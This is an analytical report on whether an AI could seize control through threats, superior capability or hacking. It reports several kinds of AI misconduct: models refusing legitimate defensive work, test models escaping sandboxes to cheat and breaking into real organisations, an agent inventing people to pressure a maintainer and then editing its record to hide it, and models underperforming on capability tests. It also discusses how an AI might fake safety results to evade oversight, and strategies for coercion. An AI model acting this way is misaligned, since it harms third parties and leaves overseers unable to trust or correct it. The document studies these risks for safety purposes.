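Patel suggested to Shulman that governments would surely see that losing most of their population was better than losing all power to an AI that was obviously aiming for takeover. That amounts to setting s at 1, in which case no threat can work. Shulman replied that leaders would not see the choice so clearly, because they would be comparing certain death today with promises that might be true and some chance of catching up later. He added that an AI could make its promise more believable by releasing something that kills slowly and giving the remedy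 to those who surrender, since everybody could then see that they were surviving.

The AI's dependence on people makes the threat less credible. If it still needs human technicians and electricity, killing most of humanity would probably destroy it too, and governments might refuse to give in. Shulman argues that mutual destruction may deter an AI less than it deters a country. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so the goals that survive training may not include the survival of any particular copy. For an AI with such goals, a few surviving copies in a remote place would be enough, provided they had equipment that could rebuild industry from scratch. But Shulman calls that "a very extreme technological demand", and an AI without such equipment would have more to lose than its threat implied. A threat to one city would be easier to believe, though it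 would frighten fewer governments.

### Getting the message across

A threat works only if people know who is making it and what they want. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that show how a threat could fail for this reason. The participants, who included current and former American officials, played the president's most senior security advisers. They learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they found out that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

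The right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, participants saw an act of war that called for military moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very difficult. An AI that attacked anonymously to frighten the United States into submission might therefore start a war between the United States and China. That would suit an AI that wanted chaos, but it wouldn't make anyone obey the AI.

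The AI in the exercises sent no messages and made no demands, so Smith and colleagues did not test whether officials would give in. Participants did say they needed to understand a rogue AI's motives to communicate with it. An AI that wanted obedience would have to solve this problem by identifying itself and proving it was behind the attack. Doing so would end the secrecy that RAND considers essential in its extinction study. It would also show the great powers that they had a common enemy, and that what looked like an ordinary computer failure was something much worse.

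### Demands people can meet

It is usually easier to stop people from doing something than to make them do it. Officials can comply with "Leave the data centres alone" simply by holding back, and the demand matters mainly to the few governments that have large data centres within reach. "Build us a robot factory" requires thousands of people to cooperate for months, any of whom could delay, make deliberate mistakes or warn somebody. Shulman's AI sensibly begins with the easier demand, but it still has to get construction going somewhere, so he gives it technology to trade as well as a weapon.

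Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI could warn each government that a rival would accept the deal if it refused. Rivalry between governments is a real weakness, but exploiting it takes bargaining skill, which an AI that is brilliant at biology may not have. Nobody can surrender on behalf of humanity, so an AI that needed every nuclear power to hold back would have to persuade each of them separately, and one refusal could start the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

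### Surviving retaliation

If people refused to give in, the AI would have to survive their response. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three ways the United States could strike at an AI that had already spread around the world.

The most drastic way to fight the AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Data centres might shield their computers from much of the effect, while damage to power grids could leave people less able to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack on them and retaliate.

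Shutting down the internet would cut off essential services, and it probably wouldn't work completely because the network has many alternative routes. Using other AI programs to hunt the rogue one is still speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop such an AI reliably.

This helps Shulman's case, but only for an AI that has already spread. Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which could be effective against an AI that ran in a few known places. Shulman notes that giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify. An AI that was brilliant only at biology might still be running in one of them when it made its threat, and somebody might switch it off before it could act. To guard against that, it would have to copy itself elsewhere beforehand or arrange for the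 weapon to go off without it.

### Checking that people obey

An AI could check compliance with some demands more easily than others. It would know at once if somebody bombed its data centre, as long as it had a copy running elsewhere. It would have much more trouble detecting a small group developing a vaccine, or engineers meeting without their phones to plan a power cut.

Patel raised the examples of the Taliban and the Vietcong, who outlasted a far better-equipped American army. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical and legal limits and concern for their reputation kept them from crushing the resistance. An AI might have no such limits. It could also monitor every person alive, because the world's billions of smartphones have enough cameras and microphones to do so, and the AI would have the labour to go through all the recordings.

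His answer assumes that a government has already surrendered and that the AI can use force against individuals. Before that point, an AI that can only threaten a plague has no small punishment to use, whereas the German occupiers could arrest a single saboteur. The AI can hardly kill a hundred million people because a few engineers held a secret meeting, but if it ignores the meeting, others will learn that they can safely do the same. The surveillance would also depend on phone and data networks that people could switch off. Until the AI had its own police, human or robotic, people could obey it in public while preparing to fight back.

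## How strong must a capability be to count?

The level of hacking, persuasion or scientific ability an AI would need to take over depends on how good the defenders are, how much harm or control is in question, and how much being more capable improves either side's chance of winning.

### Crucial capabilities

People worry about superintelligence because such a system would, by assumption, have every ability it needed to take over the world. Sotala points out that an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were mediocre at everything else. He calls them "crucial capabilities" and focuses on three that could do great damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The same reasoning is a reply to people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI would only have to excel in the dimensions that matter for taking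 over.

Sotala suggests asking how good an AI would have to be at a crucial capability to be dangerous, where "dangerous" can mean anything from a local disaster to domination. The answer varies with circumstances. For example, the skill at biological warfare needed to threaten the world depends on how well the world can defend itself against biological attack. Great harm does not always require superhuman intelligence, and Sotala gives the example of a person who controls a nuclear arsenal.

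The level of capability needed to defeat the defences can change while the AI stays the same. It rises if hospitals stockpile masks and vaccines, and falls if a utility connects its power stations to the internet. Even a thorough test of the AI alone cannot show whether it has reached that level.

### How large an advantage is enough?

Economists describe contests of this kind with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into the attacker's chance of winning. One common form is

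P = aᵐ / (aᵐ + dᵐ)

where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's, and m measures how strongly the contest rewards the side that puts in more. A lottery has an m of 1, since somebody who holds two of the three tickets wins two times in three. In a chess match m is much higher, because the better player nearly always wins. The figures below only illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real attack.

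| Attacker's effort compared with the defender's | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 84% |
| 2 times | 67% | 94% |
| 3 times | 75% | 99% |
| 9 times | 90% | 99.98% |

The parameter m measures how strongly relative effort affects the odds of winning. To win 90% of the time, the attacker needs nine times the defender's effort if m is 1, but only about 1.7 times if m is 4. So how much better than the defenders' a capability must be depends on the kind of contest as well as on the AI. The value of m matters more when an attack has to get through several layers. With twice the defenders' effort at each of four layers, the attacker gets past all four about 20% of the time if m is 1 and 78% of the time if m is 4.

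"Effort" can mean money, capability or whatever each side gives up. Capability is the natural choice for an AI, but we have no common unit for comparing, for example, an AI's skill at deceiving bank staff with the staff's skill at spotting deception. The formula is therefore much more useful for seeing what the answer depends on than for calculating it.

### Why growth can favour attackers first and defenders later

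In this formula only the ratio matters, so an attacker with two units against one has the same chance as an attacker with 200 against 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that real contests often behave differently. A country that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection from it, because an invader can go round. If both sides double their spending, the defender can close the gap, and the balance shifts sharply in its favour. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940.

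They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system has N flaws that nobody has found yet, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a "zero day", a flaw it can exploit because the defenders don't know about it, whenever it finds one that they have missed. If A is the attacker's effort and D the defenders', the expected number of zero days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

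With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. That number rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine units each and zero at ten.

At low levels of effort, attackers and defenders tend to find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. As effort grows, the defenders find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect "gap exploitation" and the second "defensive saturation". An attacker with twice the defenders' effort does better for a while, and has five zero days when the defenders have found five flaws. But once the defenders have found every flaw, the attacker has none left to use, however skilled it is at finding them.

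This pattern is sure to appear if four conditions hold:

- The attacker gains almost nothing at a point that the defenders cover fully.
- With enough investment, the defenders can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, they leave gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but a single success does real damage.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target, an average of one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. In such a contest, growth on both sides helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and attacks that trick people, such as phishing, for future work, so their paper does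 not settle whether biology and manipulation are more like software or missiles.

The software model also simplifies real software by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that further effort keeps finding flaws at the same rate, and that nobody adds new flaws. The first two assumptions matter less than the third. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that diminishing returns do not remove the pattern, and that overlapping discoveries help the defenders. Overlap is likely if both sides search with similar AI tools. The third assumption matters more because defenders can reach saturation only if they find flaws faster than programmers or AI coding systems create them. The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defenders find it. In practice, they have to write a repair and get people to install it, and a fast attacker could strike before they finish.

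Even if all the assumptions held, defenders would still face two problems. The result applies when both sides grow together, but the attacker alone might have a decisive capability. Takeover is also irreversible by definition, so if an AI succeeded during the years when growth favoured attackers, defenders could not use the advantage that later growth would have given them.

### What "stronger" can mean

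An AI can be stronger than its opponents in five ways, which the single letter a in the formula lumps together.

Quality is how good the AI's best work is. For some problems, nothing can substitute for it. A thousand people who can't follow a proof, for example, won't find the mistake in it by working in parallel. People who picture a superhuman hacker or scientist are usually thinking of quality.

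Speed matters when the defenders need time to respond. If officials take three days to agree on disconnecting a network, an AI that works ten times as fast as a human team can do what would take the team a month before they act. The AI company Anthropic already sells some extra speed. Its announcement of its newest models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), offers output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Speed helps less when the AI has to wait for something else, such as cells growing in a laboratory or an official who answers letters once a week.

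An AI can also run as many copies of itself as it has computers for. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that an extra copy of software often costs very little to run, and that the cost falls as computing gets cheaper. Copies are most useful for work that divides easily, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws, and less useful for persuading a single suspicious general. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so running ten thousand of them gives fewer than ten thousand independent attempts.

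Reliability over many steps is easy to overlook because short tests don't reveal it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a thousand steps without an error, it would need to get each one right about 99.93% of the time. An AI that notices and repairs its mistakes can succeed with a much lower success rate per step, provided that the mistakes don't alert anybody. A system that produces one exceptional result in ten tries may be excellent at science and still be very unlikely to succeed at a secret operation that the first failure would expose to the police.

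The last kind of strength is the AI's lead over defenders who have similar AI. A tolerable lead could become decisive if progress speeds up, even if the lead gets no longer. Suppose skill doubles every six months on both sides and the attacker is six months ahead. The attacker is then twice as skilled as the defenders, which gives it a 67% or a 94% chance of winning in the table above. If skill doubles every three months instead, the same lead makes the attacker four times as skilled, and its chances rise to 80% or 99.6%.

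Developers can try to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This helps against human criminals who have to use the public version. It would help less if the attacker were a developer's newest, unreleased model, since outside defenders would not have it yet.

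### Where developers draw the line

Developers have to choose a capability level in advance, even though the level that is dangerous keeps changing. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which they consider stronger safeguards necessary. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

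An AI system reaches the higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons with effects at least comparable to COVID-19. To test this, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. The system meets the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

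The threshold for AI research is reached if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if improvements in computing and methods normally add up to a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would become 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the work does not always produce twice the progress. Anthropic singles out AI research partly because faster progress there could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

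Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking or manipulation, although the company tests its models for both. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd to leave hacking out of the main threats. He understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company has to deal with it in practice. Anthropic's legislative proposals do list offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks, along with biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

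OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in 2025. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. In hacking, a model counted as High if it could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting valuable security flaws. To count as Critical, it had to do something like this against many heavily protected systems without human help. OpenAI removed persuasion, which had been in the first version, whereas Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September to a framework that already covered weapons, hacking and AI research. The new threshold applied to models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

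The three companies broadly agreed that biology and AI research needed thresholds, but they disagreed about whether hacking and manipulation did. A threshold therefore reflects a company's judgement about which skills could do the most harm, and other experts could reasonably judge the same model differently.

### Which thresholds AI has reached

In biology, AI has reached the lower thresholds, or come close enough that developers act as if it had. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help with weapons. OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology in July 2025, and as High in hacking in February 2026, both times as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places it above the lower biology threshold but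 below the higher one, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, because the newer model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

Anthropic's position on AI research changed within weeks. In September, its internal measurements did not show a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. On November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had published its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold only a day earlier. Both statements can be true, because the judgement is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading. METR (2026),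 a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research.

Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold takes considerable judgement. Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It has since rewritten that threshold and the higher biology one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

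### Thresholds for safeguards, not for takeover

That combination makes sense because a threshold is meant to give warning before the worst happens. An AI that passes one may be able to help cause terrible harm but still be far from able to take control of humanity. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments stayed in power. The biology thresholds also measure how much an AI helps people who already have a motive, money and the ability to do physical work, whereas an AI attempting takeover would have to find willing helpers or do without them. The baseline for these thresholds is human experts and the models of 2023, not the vaccines, guards and investigators the AI would face.

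Surveys of experts often use a similar threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carried on as they were. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a long failure of payment systems might cost that much without giving an AI power over anybody. The dangerous capabilities category also combined deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons development and several other abilities, so the figure is not evidence that any one of them would be enough.

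One of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to loss of control. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. It requires only "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, which could influence how people train their successors and what evidence people see about their safety. The threshold can be this low because the company has already given the system access that an outside attacker would need great skill to get.

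### Abilities that matter for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues start from the other end and ask which abilities an AI would need to escape human control. Their list, which they do not claim is complete, has seven entries:

- Agentic capabilities: making and carrying out plans independently, using tools and delegating tasks, despite obstacles.
- Deception: producing false beliefs in others, including about the AI's own aims and actions.
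- Theory of mind: working out what people believe and want, and how they reason.
- Situational awareness: using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.
- Oversight evasion: getting round monitoring or disabling it.
- Persuasion: convincing people to believe or do something.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: making and maintaining copies or variants of itself.

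The list of seven abilities leaves out biology and scientific research. Hacking is not listed separately either, although Bengio and colleagues mention cyberattacks as one way to stop people from regaining control. These omissions are understandable because the list covers getting free and staying free, and a weapon would matter mostly after that. An AI that was exceptional at biology but poor at all seven abilities might be extremely dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, yet unable to do much on its own. RAND's requirements for extinction overlap with the list on deception and survival, but add control over physical systems.

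Experts disagree about which combination of abilities an AI system would need and how strong each would have to be. Agreeing on a level for each ability would not be enough, because abilities can interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well. For example, moderate skill at deception might be harmless in a system that cannot tell when people are watching, but much more dangerous in one that can.

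Some of these abilities also make a model's capabilities harder to measure. In some experiments, AI models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. If a future model did this undetected, its developers could conclude that it was below a threshold it had already passed.

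## Could hacking alone be enough?

Most of the defences people would use against a dangerous AI depend on computers, so an AI that was exceptional only at hacking might weaken many of them at once. It would still need a way to use its control of computers to control people.

### The case for a single decisive skill

Carl Shulman told Patel that people could lose control early without noticing. Developers would have trained an AI not to shoot people or seize territory, so if it openly does either, their controls must already have failed. Those controls run on computers and include the software that adjusts a model in response to human feedback, the tools researchers use to look inside it, and any lie detector they might one day build. An AI that took over the servers it ran on could alter all of them.

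This would be a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier, and it could spread well beyond the developer. Security teams use software to watch for intruders. Many alarms, cameras and door locks run on networks, and officials receive most of their warnings by phone or email.

The AI would not have to escape. In Shulman's scenario it stays where it is and shows its developers a "Potemkin village" of successful safety tests, while people go on building data centres and robots for it. Staying might suit it better than fleeing, because giant server farms are few and easy to identify. If the AI also helped to design later models and machines, it could leave weaknesses in them that it could exploit later. A government that had built a largely automated army on such software might not discover the weaknesses until the army ignored an order.

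Patel compared this to a demonstration by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. In his Turing Award lecture, Thompson described altering a tool for building software so that it secretly gave him access to the programs it built. Nothing suspicious remained in the code that people would read. Patel recalled that this gave Thompson access to every Unix machine, but Thompson didn't claim that much in the lecture. The demonstration shows that reading a program's code can't prove it safe if someone hostile controls the tools that build it.

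Shulman's scenario depends on more than hacking. He assumes that many AI systems act together and that none gives the others away. The false picture also has to last for months or years. A hacker can change what a screen shows, but knowing what thousands of engineers expect to see and keeping every report consistent takes skill at deception and planning. Some evidence lies outside the servers, for example in electricity meters, in another company's network equipment and with customers who notice odd behaviour. Shulman accepts that people could still physically destroy the servers.

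### How good AI is at hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It limited access to companies in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes them as a few major technology companies.

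Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of turning a known flaw into a working attack. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure the second skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

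The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million of free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good.

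Neither kind of evidence shows how well the model would do against people trying to stop it. The benchmarks are mostly puzzles about software that doesn't change, and the Glasswing companies wanted the model to find flaws in their software.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a more realistic test called a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for its first two ranges, where the model began with access to the network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added a much harder range.

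| Range | Model | Successful runs | Active defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | No |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | No |

AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that experts recommend, and AISI did not plant a way in, although it had done so in earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief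 executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would be very unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%. That figure can't be used to estimate its success rate on a network whose owners respond to attacks.

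Speed would help against active defenders, however. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, a figure chosen only for illustration. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would then have an 11% chance of going unnoticed, compared with 45% for one lasting 15.4 hours. The newer model would be about four times as likely to finish unseen, even if it were no better at hiding.

Real products are still harder to hack than simulated networks in some ways. The security firm Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware, which measures them against the work of a product's designers more than against a live security team. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "elite" category. The previous model solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium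 and hard challenges.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for hacking, Critical, when it launched the model in November. OpenAI says a model can earn this rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with the rating. So by OpenAI's own standard, an AI with exceptional hacking skill already exists, and it has not taken over anything. That is weak evidence against a decisive hacking capability, since the model may never have tried, but it does show that the other defences don't automatically fail when a model reaches Critical.

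Such skill won't stay with a few companies for long, either. In July, AISI estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model, whose developer published its weights in November, matched Anthropic's best model of June on three newer ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and those people can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have to plan for attackers using unrestricted AI that hacks about as well as last summer's best models.

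### The test models that broke into real systems

In July and August 2026, developers and testers disclosed that AI models had gone beyond their test environments and acted against real organisations. These cases offer some evidence of what happens when the target has defenders.

OpenAI disclosed the most serious case first. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* reports that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a hacking test. They used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their sealed environment and onto the internet. They then worked out that the answers were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and software, and hacked into it. Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of its own AI models. It asked Anthropic's models to help with the defence, but they refused because the work looked too much like an attack. It then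 used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

Anthropic then searched its records of more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. It found three break-ins, the earliest in April. The models were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside firm. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and took several hundred rows of its data. Another published malicious software that stole login details from a security company. The methods were basic, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), and two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the break-ins. Only the newest of the models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic thought even that model had gone too far.

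AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident, in which AISI had deliberately given models internet access while they attacked a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and about a fifth of its 43 runs included at least one. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents in separate runs also found and reused accounts that another agent had left for them.

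This activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. The team stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of those 19 actions came from one of its models. It also described a separate case at Irregular, where a setup error had given a model internet access. The model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and told those affected, and OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests. In October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on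 internet access and live monitoring.

Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed avoidable mistakes in the test environments. That fairly describes most of the cases, but is not very reassuring. The slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model have holes because people make avoidable mistakes, and these organisations were among those with most cause to be careful. The OpenAI case also involved more than a mistake, because the models broke through a barrier OpenAI had built to contain them.

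Defenders had mixed success. Hugging Face caught its intruder, one maintainer spotted bad code, and AISI's general monitoring detected the activity after three days, while two organisations missed their intruders entirely. But the models were trying to finish a test, not to gain lasting control. A hostile AI would have more reason to hide and keep its access, though defenders who detected it would also have more reason to search every other system it might have touched.

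Criminals have begun to use AI agents too. In September, defenders were issuing fixes at record rates, but there was no matching rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and in more places.

### What stolen money can buy

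An AI with access to the world's computers could steal money. North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and Shulman considers North Korea's skills far weaker than those of the United States or China. The AI could use the money to rent servers and hire people online without their knowing who was paying them.

Shulman says, "You're not going to build a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions". The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on its armed forces. Theft on that scale would also alert every bank and government, and they could freeze accounts, reverse transfers or even suspend a payment system. An AI might be able to block some of these measures, but its money would then buy only what frightened people were still willing to sell for it.

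Money also doesn't guarantee obedience. People hired by an anonymous employer can quit, talk to the police or steal from it. An AI employer can't visit them, and once they suspect it is an AI, it has to keep their loyalty by persuasion or threats, which require different skills from hacking.

### Breaking infrastructure and running it

NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. States have been hacking critical infrastructure for years, and the effects have usually been temporary.

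The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. Just before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. The Ukrainians found other ways to communicate, and Russia still needed soldiers, missiles and artillery to take territory.

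The NotPetya attack of 2017 did more damage than any of these, roughly $10 billion by an American government estimate. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread around the world. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days rebuilding about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It recovered its directory of users and access rights from one machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived.

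In each case the hackers did real harm, but people then repaired or replaced what they had lost. None of these operations gave the attacker lasting control over anybody, even though an army supported two of them.

An AI might still achieve more than this record suggests. States usually prefer to keep their access for spying, and they fear retaliation. They also have few expert hackers, so they attack only a few targets at a time, a limit an AI doesn't share. If breaking into a real network cost the same $168 as a typical run on Zero Energy, attacking 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million.

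Attacks on that scale could overwhelm repair crews. Suppose a country's engineers can restore 20 substations a day. They would need two and a half days to repair 50, but more than eight months to repair 5,000. Long blackouts stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries, so hacking alone could plausibly kill very large numbers of people. In the terms used earlier, that could be a major strategic advantage without being a takeover.

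The AI would need the same infrastructure in working order to rule. Hacking can open a circuit breaker, but it can't replace a burnt-out transformer or clear a fallen line. The AI's servers would need electricity, cooling and spare parts. It could leave the power stations that supplied them running, but a data centre that still had power during a blackout would be an obvious place to look for the AI.

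Visible damage also ends the secrecy that Shulman's scenario depends on. While nobody suspects anything, people keep the servers running and may even build more. After a wave of blackouts, they would disconnect networks, operate equipment by hand and distrust what they saw on their screens. An AI could use its access to hide or to attack, but by attacking it would lose much of the benefit of hiding.

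Preparing a huge attack quietly would also be difficult. If each network's owners had only a 1% chance of noticing the intruder, an AI that entered five networks would have about a 5% chance of being noticed at least once, and an AI that entered 500 would have a more than 99% chance. One discovery could expose the other intrusions if the AI had used similar tools in all of them. Hacking is therefore most dangerous where a few computers control a great deal, such as an AI developer's own servers.

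### Weapons

Stopping a weapon from working is easier than making it fire at a chosen target. Hacking might blind a radar or ground a squadron, but even disabling every army in the world would not give an AI one of its own. Tanks and warships need crews. An AI could send them false orders, but it would have to deceive officers who can telephone someone to check. Nuclear arsenals use isolated equipment and require people to act together. An AI might also help a country find hidden missile submarines, though that would depend more on sensors and science than on hacking.

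Hacking can supply physical force only through uncrewed weapons and robots, because whoever controls their software controls what they do. Patel suggested that people would surely not give one AI full access to every robot. Shulman replied that such precautions would not help if AI systems had already designed the robots' software to be vulnerable.

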